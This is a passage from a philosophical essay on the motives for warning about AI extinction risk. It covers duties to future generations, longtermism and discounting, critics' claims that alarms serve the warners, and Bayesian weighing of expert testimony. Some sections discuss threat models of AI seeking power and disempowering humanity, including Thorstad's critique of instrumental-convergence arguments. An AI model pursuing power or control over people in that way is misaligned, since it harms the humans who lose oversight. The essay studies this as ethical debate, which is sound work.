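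Greaves is probably right that the four reasons are not independent. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, similarly suggested that love of humanity may be the basic reason. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, also thought that people's attachment to humanity explains their concern better than their contribution to its welfare does.

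But if this criticism is correct, it also answers the charge of disguised selfishness. A researcher finds the end of humanity demoralising because she wanted future patients to recover. The benefit she gets from humanity's survival depends on her already caring about other people, as in Butler's point about the satisfaction of helping.

Meijers and Wolters had a different worry, that such reasons may be fairly trivial. Ending global poverty might give meaning to the lives of people in rich countries, but this is a minor reason to end it compared with how bad poverty is for the poor. Likewise, if extinction would be terrible for other reasons, its effect on a historian's morale hardly matters. Scheffler's account still helps explain how someone could be strongly motivated by the fate of people she will never meet, without first accepting a moral theory about them.

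### "What has posterity ever done for me?"

The question "What has posterity ever done for me?" was already an old joke when John Stuart Mill mentioned it in Parliament in 1866. The American economist Robert Heilbroner used it as the title of an essay in 1975, when many people feared that the world was running out of resources. He quoted another economist whose response to the possible end of human life was "So what?" Heilbroner was appalled, but he could find no rational argument that would persuade such a person to care about posterity. He trusted instead in a sense of responsibility that people feel even though they cannot prove they should.

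Heilbroner mostly used "rational" to describe arguments that appeal to self-interest, and self-interest unsurprisingly can't justify sacrifices for people who will live after one's death. If he meant that reason alone can't make anyone care about the future, Hume would have agreed, but would have added that reason alone can't make anyone care about their own old age either.

The philosopher Ernest Partridge responded to Heilbroner's challenge in 1981. He argued that healthy people need what he called self-transcendence, which means identifying with something larger and longer-lasting than themselves, such as a science, a community or an ideal. In his view, caring only about oneself makes a person worse off, and posterity benefits the living by giving them something beyond themselves to care about.

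A man can't satisfy this need by pretending to care about the future of physics in order to feel fulfilled. He has to care about physics for its own sake. So although the need sounds like self-interest, self-interest could at most give him a reason to become someone who cares. Once he cared, he would be acting for the sake of physics.

But Partridge's claim is about human psychology, and it may not be true of everyone. Some people seem content with their gardens and their friends. Others may satisfy the need through something that won't outlast them, such as a dance company they expect to close when they retire. Greaves doubted that wanting future people to need you is even healthy, and suggested that appreciating what is good here and now might be better.

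*Why we need future generations* (2022) gives a more practical answer. The prospect of future generations benefits people who are already alive because it keeps them planning ahead and preserving capital. For example, a couple of 60 can buy a house and expect to sell it at 80, partly because they expect younger people to want houses.

However, the price of the house depends on people's belief that there will be future generations. An egoist who secretly learned that humanity would end soon after his death would want everyone else to keep believing in the future, at least until he had sold the house. The economic argument could therefore give him a reason to keep quiet about a danger, because a warning might scare off buyers. Someone who cares about the people who would have lived in the house after him has a reason to warn others.

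### Is the legacy motive selfish?

Egoists will find it hard to count the wish to be remembered as self-interest, because its benefit comes after death, even though the wish seems more self-centred than loving one's grandchildren. If self-interest ends at death, a woman who dies in 2050 gains nothing from a good reputation in 2100. Parfit's Success Theory counts some of what happens after death, so on that theory her reputation can benefit her, but so can the fate of the people she tried to protect.

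Scheffler thought that people want to be remembered partly because it makes the future feel less alien. A future that contains people who knew you is "more like a party one had to leave early" than a room full of strangers. The people who remember you will also die before long, but you can want to be remembered without having any false beliefs about this, and Scheffler couldn't see what else would make the wish irrational. He also pointed out that people write wills largely to go on helping the people and causes they care about, which is another way of leaving a legacy and doesn't require anyone to admire them.

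Wanting credit and wanting to leave something good behind usually go together, but we can separate them by imagining that a woman who warns about AI must choose between two futures. In the first, AI goes well and nobody remembers her warning. In the second, AI kills most of humanity, and the survivors name a university after her. If she prefers the second, her motive is vain, even though she will never see the university. If she prefers the first, she can still hope for some credit without being selfish in a way that should worry the people she is warning.

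A vain person also has a reason to prevent human extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to remember her. But she needs only enough survivors to preserve her reputation, and her vanity gives her no reason to care whether they are happy.

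## The view that people not yet born are owed a warning

Love of descendants and the wish for a legacy give only the people who feel them a reason to warn. Many moral philosophers think we owe something to people not yet born, whether or not we care about them. If these philosophers are right, a childless man of 78 who doesn't care how history remembers him could still have a duty to warn about AI.

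The argument for a duty to warn people not yet born starts from ordinary cases. If you see a rock falling towards a stranger and a shout would save her, you ought to shout, because the harm is grave and shouting takes almost no effort. Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The fact that the child wasn't born when you dropped the glass would be a poor excuse. If somebody else dropped it and only you know it is there, you should at least tell someone.

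An unborn child can't hear a warning, so it has to be addressed to living people who could remove the danger. Birnbacher (2006), in *What motivates us to care for the (distant) future?*, points out that children and grandchildren can protest against the burdens we leave them, but great-grandchildren can protest only through someone alive who speaks for them. They also can't correct anyone who speaks for them badly.

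### Does distance in time matter?

Sidgwick thought that the date of a harm makes no difference to how much it matters. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley use the same premise to argue for longtermism in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

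Economists, however, usually discount the future. At a yearly rate r, they multiply a benefit t years away by 1/(1 + r)^t. At 3%, a life 100 years away is multiplied by 1/1.03^100, or about 0.05, so saving one person today would be slightly better than saving 19 people a century from now. One death today would outweigh more than two million deaths 500 years from now. If the population stayed constant forever, the whole future of humanity would count for about as much as the next 33 years do without discounting.

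Many reasons for discounting apply to money rather than lives. A hundred dollars invested at 3% grows to about $1,900 in a century, and people will probably be richer by then, so an extra dollar will do less for them. But neither fact makes a death in 2126 less bad. Uncertainty is a better reason, since a distant harm may never happen. But we can allow for this by multiplying the harm by its probability, and there's no reason to expect that probability to fall by exactly 3% a year. The remaining reason is pure time preference, which means caring less about a harm merely because it comes later.

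One argument for pure time preference is that people may favour those close to them, and the next generation is closer to us than the tenth. Parfit accepted that this could justify giving our children some priority. But he denied that the weight we give to later people's interests should shrink towards zero, or that special ties excuse seriously harming strangers.

A more serious argument for discounting is that if every future person counts as much as we do, each generation might have to live in near-poverty to invest for the many who come after it. The economist Kenneth Arrow defended discounting partly for this reason. Parfit answered that we should then limit how much anyone has to sacrifice, instead of pretending that later people matter less. A discount rate would let us ignore a distant catastrophe even if preventing it required no sacrifice from us.

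Most people feel less strongly about distant harms. Birnbacher thinks this shows weak motivation rather than a judgement that those harms matter less. A person who discounts the future may know exactly how bad a harm will be and still do little about it, unlike a mountaineer who misjudges how hard a climb will be.

The case against pure time preference therefore seems strong for deaths, but incomplete. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) admitted that even utilitarians might have to compromise if their actions could affect infinitely many people.

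### How many people there could be

If later lives count equally, their number matters. Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of roughly 10^13 stars that includes our galaxy. If an average star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. He calculated that each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

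Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so a delay of that length would be worth it to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By the same reasoning, waiting 70 years for safer AI would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than seven millionths of a percentage point.

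Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defended a bolder claim, that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, even a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with 10 billion lives per century, gives an expected 10^14 future people. After including the chance that people settle space or create digital minds, they put the figure at 10^24 or more. They estimated that spending $250 billion on pandemic protection would reduce the risk of extinction this century by about 1 in 2.2 million. That is about 200 million future lives per $100, compared with 0.025 lives for the best charities that help people now.

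The size of this advantage depends almost entirely on space settlement and digital minds. With 10^14 future people instead of 10^24, the same $100 would save about 0.02 future lives, slightly fewer than the charities save today. But warning about AI can be much cheaper than preparing for pandemics. If a warner has a one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction, the expected benefit is 100 million future lives even with only 10^14 future people.

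### Whom would we wrong?

Suppose governments listen to the warnings and slow AI down. People then take different jobs and meet different partners, and even couples who would have met anyway conceive at different times, so they have different children. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed if governments had not slowed AI down. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He asked how many people could truthfully claim they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

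Suppose governments ignore the warnings, and by 2200 people live like well-fed pets in a world that AI systems run. Their lives are worth living, though not as good as the lives of free people would have been. It's hard to see whom we would have wronged. The people of 2200 would never have existed if we had chosen differently, and the free people who would have lived instead don't exist, so they can't complain.

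Parfit concluded that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. In his view, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. Some philosophers think instead that we can wrong people without making them worse off, for example by leaving them no say in how they live. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen found plausible grounds in the problem for denying that we always ought to do what would be best for the far future.

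The problem doesn't arise for every distant harm. The broken glass affects nobody until the child steps on it, so the child would have existed anyway and has an ordinary complaint against whoever left it there. A hidden flaw in an AI system would be similar if it affected nobody until it killed people in 2110.

Parfit's rule for equal numbers can't settle how bad extinction would be, because no people would exist afterward. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most readers to think the greater difference was between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, and humanity's history might continue for another billion years.

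Someone with a person-affecting view, who counts only the interests of people who already exist, disagrees. She thinks extinction would be terrible because it would kill 8 billion people, but that the lives that never begin would add nothing to the loss. This view has some appeal, since a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, even if the child would have been happy.

One problem with the view is that, taken strictly, it gives no weight to misery in 2200 either, since none of the people who would suffer exist yet. Most people who find the view attractive would want an exception for misery. But then they have to explain why a future life's being bad is a reason not to create it, while its being good is not a reason to create it.

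A person-affecting view can still support warnings about AI. Bostrom calculated that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then alive. He considered this comparable to world poverty or disease, so very important but not more important than everything else. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have since argued that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they consider only their present citizens. But people alive today may also need new medical technology to avoid dying of old age, so a person-affecting view can favour faster technological development as well as safety. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper.

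People who disagree about the value of future lives can agree that it is worth warning about a danger that comes within a few decades, and disagree only about how much to give up for the warning. But someone with a strict person-affecting view has no reason to warn about a danger that comes in 2200.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI with the wrong values could also fill the future with bad lives. According to Thornley, they hold that preventing this is important on all plausible moral views. That is true only if the strict view, which gives bad future lives no weight, is implausible.

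### Jonas and the bad prognosis

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people who don't exist have no right to be born, but that we have a duty to make sure there are people in the future. He thought this duty doesn't depend on how many future people there could be.

The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy and Faith* quotes Hans Jonas's rule that we must never gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". The word "essence" matters because people could survive losing control of AI and still lose much of what makes their lives human.

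Jonas thought that modern technology had made the effects of human action too large and too new to predict from experience. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which people imagine what could go wrong to discover what they would hate to lose. He thought we have a duty to imagine these distant effects and to let ourselves be moved by them. When forecasts conflict and humanity itself is at stake, he gave the bad forecast precedence over the good one. In his view, nobody may risk everyone's future for benefits that humanity can live without, even though a person may risk their own savings to get rich.

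Jonas also defended alarmists against a complaint like Jensen Huang's, that Hinton's predictions have all been wrong. People give such warnings to prevent the disaster, so if they succeed, they will appear to have been mistaken. This is a fair point, but the same defense could be made of bad warnings, since no disaster follows an alarm about a harmless technology either.

Hans Jonas's rule that we should give bad prognoses more weight than good ones is difficult to apply when every option could lead to catastrophe. An AI system might help someone create a pandemic, or it might help scientists stop one. We can therefore predict disaster whether or not people build it, and we still have to ask how likely each disaster is. Critics of the precautionary principle raise the same difficulty. Bertrand (2019) examines that principle's connection with Jonas in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the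 Future, and Precaution*.

### From accepting the duty to acting on it

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it, including which generation they belonged to. He assumed that everyone choosing belonged to the same generation. They could then decide to save nothing for posterity, because their choice couldn't change what earlier generations had saved for them. Rawls therefore assumed that they would care about their immediate successors, as heads of families care about their children and grandchildren.

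He later replaced this assumption by asking which rule the parties would want all earlier generations to have followed. He had used the original assumption to work out what is fair, without claiming that parents really behave this way. It also did little for anyone born in 2200, except through each generation's care for the next.

Birnbacher considers real people, who often accept duties to the distant future but do little about them. In a 2001 survey in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, half of respondents thought the climate problem had a high or very high potential for catastrophe, but only 11% connected responsibility for it with their own behaviour. He distinguishes between accepting a rule, adopting it as one's own, recognising when it applies, and acting on it. For example, an AI engineer may sincerely believe that nobody should endanger future generations but fail to notice that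 her own project might do so.

He gives several reasons why the duty motivates people weakly. Future people are faceless to us, and they can't reward or punish us. We also can't be sure that our efforts will help them, or that the generations in between will continue the work. In *Emotions for Future People*, Andina and Sacco (2023) similarly argue that our feelings for future people are limited because it isn't settled who they will be and they may be different from us.

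Birnbacher therefore puts more trust in indirect motives, which aim at something closer but help the distant future as a side effect. His main example is Passmore's chain of love, which he illustrates with a small model. Let u be a generation's own welfare and W its total welfare, including what it gets from seeing its children and grandchildren do well:

W(n) = u(n) + 0.5 × W(n+1) + 0.25 × W(n+2)

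He imagines six generations, with an energy shortage that begins in the fourth. If nobody prepares for it, the generations' own welfare levels are 2, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the first generation's total is about 5.9. If the first generation gives up one unit to develop a new energy source, the levels become 1, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, and its total rises to 7.75. The first generation gains from the sacrifice even though it cares directly only about the next two generations.

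The numbers are invented, and Birnbacher himself calls the model "hopelessly unrealistic" because it treats each generation as a single agent. In practice, rich parents leave money to children who would have been rich anyway, while the people most exposed to future shortages have the least to spare.

Birnbacher also includes attachment to an activity or to a cause that will outlast its members, which Passmore and Partridge described. He thinks such causes can do harm as well as good, because colonialism and world revolution were long-term causes too. Members of such a movement may never discover that they were wrong about the future, and people who organise their lives around preventing an AI catastrophe face the same danger.

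Societies can make up for weak motives by binding themselves in advance. The German constitution commits the state to consider future generations, and many governments have independent expert bodies to advise them. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. But Birnbacher observes that politicians sometimes take twenty or thirty years to act on expert warnings, as they did with climate change. Some delay is reasonable, because experts also raise false alarms, such as, in his view, the German warnings about dying forests. If Hinton is right that AI smarter than people could arrive within ten years, a twenty-year delay would be too long.

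### How much the living should give up

In the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach ask how much people should sacrifice for future generations, and who gets to decide. They imagine governments devoting a quarter of all human resources to defence against asteroids. This would be absurd, although the threat is real and deserves some money. A government can't spend the same money on both preparing for future pandemics and treating today's diseases. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues add that talk of human extinction makes present harms from AI, such as biased algorithms and the loss of privacy, seem trivial.

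Greaves and MacAskill claim only that we should choose an action with much better effects than the alternatives if it requires comparatively little sacrifice from us and violates no serious moral constraint. If an interview with Hinton does any good, it probably meets these conditions. A young researcher who would lose her career and her visa by speaking out may not have the same duty, though she might still choose to do it.

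This limits what the warner has to give up, but not what she asks of others. If she persuades a government to delay a medical technology, patients may die waiting for it. Mogensen rejects the idea that high enough stakes make all other duties and permissions insignificant. Greaves and Tarsney also acknowledge, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, which is far from demanding very large investments in the far future. These points weaken the case for warning less than the case for spending a quarter of the world's resources, because a warning leaves other people free to judge what it is worth.

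A harder problem is that the chance of success may be tiny. Spending $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe may seem fanatical when the same money would almost certainly help many people now. In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) argues that strong longtermism conflicts with views on which many small claims can't add up to outweigh a large one. Greaves and MacAskill respond that refusing ever to chase tiny chances also has implausible consequences, and that the chances may not be so tiny.

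The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that evidence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he grants that power is useful for many goals, which is also the basis of Hinton's worry. But he notes that money would be useful to him, and he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, and he finds that the leading arguments don't show this. He also asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused.

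Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power doesn't establish how far a machine would go to get it. The refusal is weaker evidence, because a chatbot's answer to a question about a plan may differ from what an AI system does while pursuing a goal. And a weak argument for a danger doesn't prove that the danger is negligible. Even a 0.1% risk of extinction, instead of Hinton's 10% to 20%, would mean 8 million expected deaths among people now alive.

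But Thorstad's doubts do affect how much people today should give up. Many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century, so if it is less dangerous than they think, poverty and global health become relatively more important. Someone who accepts his criticism might still owe later generations a warning, but she should give a lower estimate of the risk and ask people today for correspondingly smaller sacrifices.

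## The view that alarms serve the people who raise them

Some critics think that people who warn about AI benefit from doing so. After hundreds of experts signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, a law professor who specialises in AI asked on the website Flux why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". The professor knew many of the signatories, counted some as friends, and thought that most really did fear extinction, but was almost certain that they had other motives too.

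The suspicion doesn't require anyone to be lying. A scientist can be sincerely worried about AI and still be quicker to talk about it because journalists now return her calls.

### Four ways to gain from an alarm

Critics have at least four benefits in mind, and they don't all go to the same people.

An alarm can raise the standing of academics and companies working on AI. If the technology could end the world, presidents will want to talk to the people who understand it, and money may follow. The law professor expected that "mitigating the risk of extinction" would in practice mean vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs willing to talk about the far future.

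An alarm can also advertise the product, since a business that hears AI is powerful enough to destroy civilisation may decide that it needs the technology. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* reports a similar accusation from the American investor Michael Burry, who suggested that AI companies are either trying to raise their valuations before they sell shares to the public or looking for an excuse because progress has slowed. In both cases the technology would be less impressive than the warnings imply.

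Burry's explanations fit chief executives with shares to sell much better than they fit Jacob Coxon. Coxon is a 27-year-old researcher who resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private, as Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reported. If he is right, they understate their alarm in public, whereas someone using it as advertising would exaggerate it. But the public has only his account of what they say in private.

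The third possible benefit is regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. If every AI developer had to spend $10 million a year on safety tests, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a startup with $10 million in revenue would spend all of it. In January 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia asked why chief executives and people with PhDs were describing the end of the world to governments, and whether they wanted regulations that would "suffocate startups". When an interviewer asked if he meant regulatory capture, he said he didn't know, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the 'AI 'doomer narrative'*.

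The law professor suspected that companies wanted easier rules rather than stricter ones. Holding a workshop about extinction costs much less than fixing biased systems or compensating people who lose their jobs. By September 2026 Huang had a different worry. He told CBS News that "this doomsday narrative" might free companies from the liability laws that already apply to them (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*).

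These accusations need different evidence. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would presumably support some strict rules. Yet Sam Altman, who signed the statement on extinction, warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if regulation there became too burdensome. Hinton similarly told NDTV that the companies say they want regulation but generally oppose any particular regulation that somebody suggests. This opposition is evidence against the theory that they want to keep out competitors, and it fits the professor's theory better.

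Finally, talk of extinction can draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Companies would benefit from this even if nobody planned it, because they would face less pressure to spend money on addressing that harm. The professor accepted that society could in theory deal with both problems, but pointed out that money and attention are limited and that the statement called extinction a "priority".

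### Mitchell and Huang on Hinton

In May 2023 Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead Google's AI ethics team, told the Associated Press that she was upset with Hinton for not speaking out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially about the 2020 ouster of Timnit Gebru. Gebru, a colleague, had studied the harms of large language models before they became popular products. Mitchell lost her job at Google in the aftermath. ABC News reported that she called it a privilege that Hinton could skip over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

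That same week, Hinton said he had thought until very recently that the existential danger was a long way off. This explains why he didn't warn about extinction in 2020, but not why he didn't speak up for Gebru. Mitchell's criticism therefore makes it harder to see him as someone who speaks out whatever the consequences. It doesn't show that he gains anything by warning, or that his claims about extinction are false.

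It's also unclear how much Hinton's warnings distract anyone from other problems with AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, had warned about job losses, automated weapons and biased data for years before he joined the calls for a pause in 2023. Hinton now often talks about unemployment and inequality.

Huang's criticism of Hinton is broader. In an interview with the podcaster Ezra Klein, published by The New York Times on 23 September 2026, Huang said that he likes Hinton but hates his predictions, according to Ajker Patrika. Most of his criticism was about the evidence for those predictions and the effects of making them, so it would be just as relevant if Hinton had nothing to gain.

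On the evidence, Huang is right that Hinton's figure isn't scientific, since Hinton himself calls it a guess. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang also called the track record of AI "doomers" horrible. His example, according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), was Hinton's earlier advice to stop training radiologists.

Hinton was wrong to expect AI to replace radiologists as soon as he did. He also erred in the other direction, since he thought until 2023 that dangerous AI was far away. But he was right about something much bigger, the promise of neural networks, which he worked on for decades while most of his colleagues thought they were a dead end. Even in 2009, a reviewer told Bengio that a paper on neural networks had no place at a machine learning conference. Three years later Hinton and his students built an image-recognition program that beat its competitors,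 and Google bought his company for $44 million. This doesn't make him good at forecasting catastrophes, which is a different skill, but it does make "all wrong" an exaggeration.

Huang makes predictions too. He told CBS News that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Like Hinton's 10%, that figure doesn't come from a calculation, and it is a much more confident claim.

In January, Huang argued that alarm discourages investment in AI that would be safer and more useful. He later told Klein that it could also scare young people away from college by making them think AI will leave them without jobs. However, a student who skips college for that reason is reacting to a forecast about employment, not extinction.

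Huang also sometimes questions motives. Scribner notes that Huang has suggested some of the warnings are meant to create business for the cybersecurity industry. But he agrees with the people giving the warnings more than his tone suggests. He told Klein that he supports outside safety auditors, and that if AI labs really can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

### When motive matters

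The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true only by where it came from. For example, Huang told Klein that most labs put 80% of their effort into making AI more capable, whereas Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into checking its designs. He expects the labs to move towards Nvidia's balance, and thinks the computing power they use for evaluation could grow tenfold. Nvidia would presumably sell many of the chips, but the labs might still be wise to do more checking.

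Motive matters more when a claim is hard to check. An electrician who says your wiring is dangerous may just want the work, but you can ask another electrician to look at it. Readers don't have to trust Hinton to assess his argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek control, either. They can look for flaws in it, as Thorstad did. But nobody outside the companies can check Coxon's claim about what executives say in private, so its value depends on how likely he would be to make it if it were false. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% also rests partly on trust. He doesn't derive it from anything, and many people take it seriously mainly because of who he is.

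An illustrative example shows how much motive can change the value of testimony. Suppose that an expert publicly warns 60% of the time when he believes a danger is real, and 10% of the time when he doesn't. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance he warns if he believes it ÷ chance he warns if he doesn't)

The warning therefore multiplies the odds that he believes in the danger by 60/10, or 6. If you initially thought there was a 50% chance that he believed in it, you should now be about 86% confident. But suppose conferences pay well for frightening speeches, so he would warn 40% of the time even if he didn't believe in the danger. Then the warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and you should be 60% confident.

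A reward for warning makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make it evidence of safety. Even if an expert would warn just as often without believing in the danger, a reader's estimate of the risk should only return to what it was before the warning. Someone who learns that Hinton once took a speaking fee would be mistaken to feel safer than they did before hearing his warning.

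A warning can be strong evidence of what an expert believes if he has to pay to give it. Suppose he must give up a year's salary to speak. He might then warn only 30% of the time when he believes in the danger, but perhaps 1% of the time when he doesn't, so a warning multiplies the odds that he believes in it by 30. Economists call an act that insincere people would seldom pay for a costly signal. The price also makes silence less informative, because many people who do believe in the danger will keep quiet.

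### What the warners gave up

Hinton's departure from Google is a weak signal by this standard, because he was planning to retire anyway. He also kept his investment in Cohere, an AI company, and said in 2023 that he had no plans to sell because language models have many helpful uses. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was complaining at the time about fearmongering that was "detached from the reality" of what the models could do.

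However, Hinton had less to gain than most people. A warning can make an unknown researcher famous, but Hinton was already one of the best-known scientists in his field. The example depends on how often someone would warn without believing in the danger, and a rich, retired man with a secure reputation has fewer reasons to do that. He might enjoy the attention, though nobody can measure how much.

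Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, says he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, even though he expected to lose shares he had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, so he seems to have kept his. His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because he made it when he expected to lose them.

Coxon gave up shares by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees' shares vest, or become theirs to keep, only after six. "I left before any of my equity vested," he told Axios, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The value of those shares isn't public. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could gain value if his warnings made AI look more powerful. But he also accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote its shares.

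Shares are worth less to someone who thinks AI could kill everyone by 2030 than to someone who expects a long retirement. Coxon's sacrifice may therefore have felt smaller to him than it looks to others. That difference also makes the sacrifice evidence that he believed in the danger, because someone who privately thought it was nonsense would have had a strong reason to wait two more months.

Other researchers, particularly at Google, have resigned over safety after years of work, and Mills presumes that their shares had already vested. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts Coxon with these researchers. Waiting for the money makes a resignation weaker evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show that someone is insincere, because a parent with a mortgage can be terrified of AI and still wait for the shares to vest.

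Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Hardly anyone who writes a resignation post can expect that much attention, so the attention he got is weak evidence of why he wrote it. He may also have had ordinary reasons to leave, such as disliking the job. Giving up the shares shows that he wanted to leave more than he wanted the money, but it doesn't by itself show why.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Few marketing departments would want a senior employee to tell customers that the company doesn't know how to make its product safe, even if a critic could say that this still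 advertises how powerful the technology is.

Even a very costly warning doesn't show whom the warner is afraid for. Coxon is 27 and believes the disaster could come by the end of the decade, so he has good reason to fear for his own life. His lost shares are evidence that he believes in the danger, but not that he cares about people born after his death.

### The interest in reassurance

Hinton has answered such suspicions by pointing to the interests of those who play down the risks. In Las Vegas in August 2026, he said that companies investing in AI have a vested interest in telling people that it won't go rogue or cause mass unemployment, according to Egan's *Godfather of AI* for CNN. He later told NDTV that Huang, who wants to sell more chips, has a large financial interest in not slowing AI down. When Donald Trump said that the industry could police itself, Hinton asked whether tobacco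 companies should have designed the health warnings on their own packets, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

The financial interest is large. Demand for Nvidia's chips had raised its market value to $5.3 trillion by September 2026. When CBS News asked Huang why Americans should trust him on safety, he answered that Nvidia's success depends on the industry deploying its products safely. This is partly true, since a disaster would be bad for business. But a company can make a lot of money before a disaster ten years away, and if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, there is still a 90% chance that the sales will have been good for shareholders.

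Hinton's accusation affects how much evidence a reassurance from Huang provides, but it doesn't show that Huang is wrong, for the same reason that Huang's suspicions about intentions don't show that Hinton is wrong. In another invented example, suppose the head of a chip company reassures the public 95% of the time if he thinks AI is safe and 80% of the time if he thinks it is dangerous, and issues a warning the rest of the time. His reassurance multiplies the odds that he thinks AI is safe by only about 1.2. A warning would multiply the odds that he thinks it is dangerous by 4, since he would give one 20% of the time if he thought so and 5% of the time if he didn't.

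The labs buy Huang's chips, so his remark about shutting down labs that can't contain their experiments deserves more weight than his 0% estimate. He was speaking conditionally, though, and described containment as an engineering problem.

The accusation also fits some companies better than others. Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have all said publicly that AI could cause catastrophic harm and called for slower development, so Hinton can't easily accuse them of telling the public that AI won't go rogue. He complains instead that they know the risks and carry on anyway. According to the Greek news site iefimerida, he told the Guardian that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta "prefer the money".

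Critics can accuse the same industry of both exaggerating and hiding the danger without contradicting themselves, because a company might want investors to think its AI is immensely powerful and regulators to think it is under control. But almost any public statement would then fit one accusation or the other, so a critic who relies on motive alone can explain away whatever a company says.

### Sincere people can be wrong

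People have sold their homes because a preacher told them when the world would end. They were plainly sincere, but the prediction was wrong. We need to know both whether someone is sincere and how good they are at recognising danger to learn about a danger from their warning.

The earlier example can be extended to include this. Suppose that experts believe in a danger 80% of the time when it is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, and that the danger affects whether they warn only by affecting what they believe. If you could read an expert's mind and saw that he believed in it, the odds that it was real would double. A warning from an expert who warns 60% of the time when he believes in the danger and 10% when he doesn't is slightly weaker evidence. The chance that he warns is

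- 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50 if the danger is real
- 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30 if it isn't

so his warning multiplies the odds by about 1.7. For the expert who warns 40% of the time without believing in the danger, the figure is about 1.2. Someone who started out thinking there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should raise this to 11% after the less reliable warning, 16% after the more reliable one, and 18% if she could read the expert's mind. Even perfect sincerity can't take her any further, because these experts are often wrong.

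This makes Huang's complaint about track records more important than suspicions about money. If experts were equally likely to believe in the danger whether or not it existed, their belief would not be evidence of it, no matter how much they gave up to announce it.

Adding more experts strengthens the case less than we might hope. According to Dina, more than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed a letter saying that competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down alone. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so the letter is fairly good evidence that they are worried. But we can't treat each signature as independent evidence of the danger. The signatories read the same papers and talk to each other, and some of them probably took their jobs because they already believed that AI would be enormously powerful. If they are wrong about the danger,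 many of them have probably made the same mistake.

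## What self-interest alone would advise about AI, by age

Self-interest includes wanting to stay alive, as well as wanting money and attention. Someone who cared only about staying alive might have good reason to want safer AI if the harm would come within their lifetime.

### Who will still be alive?

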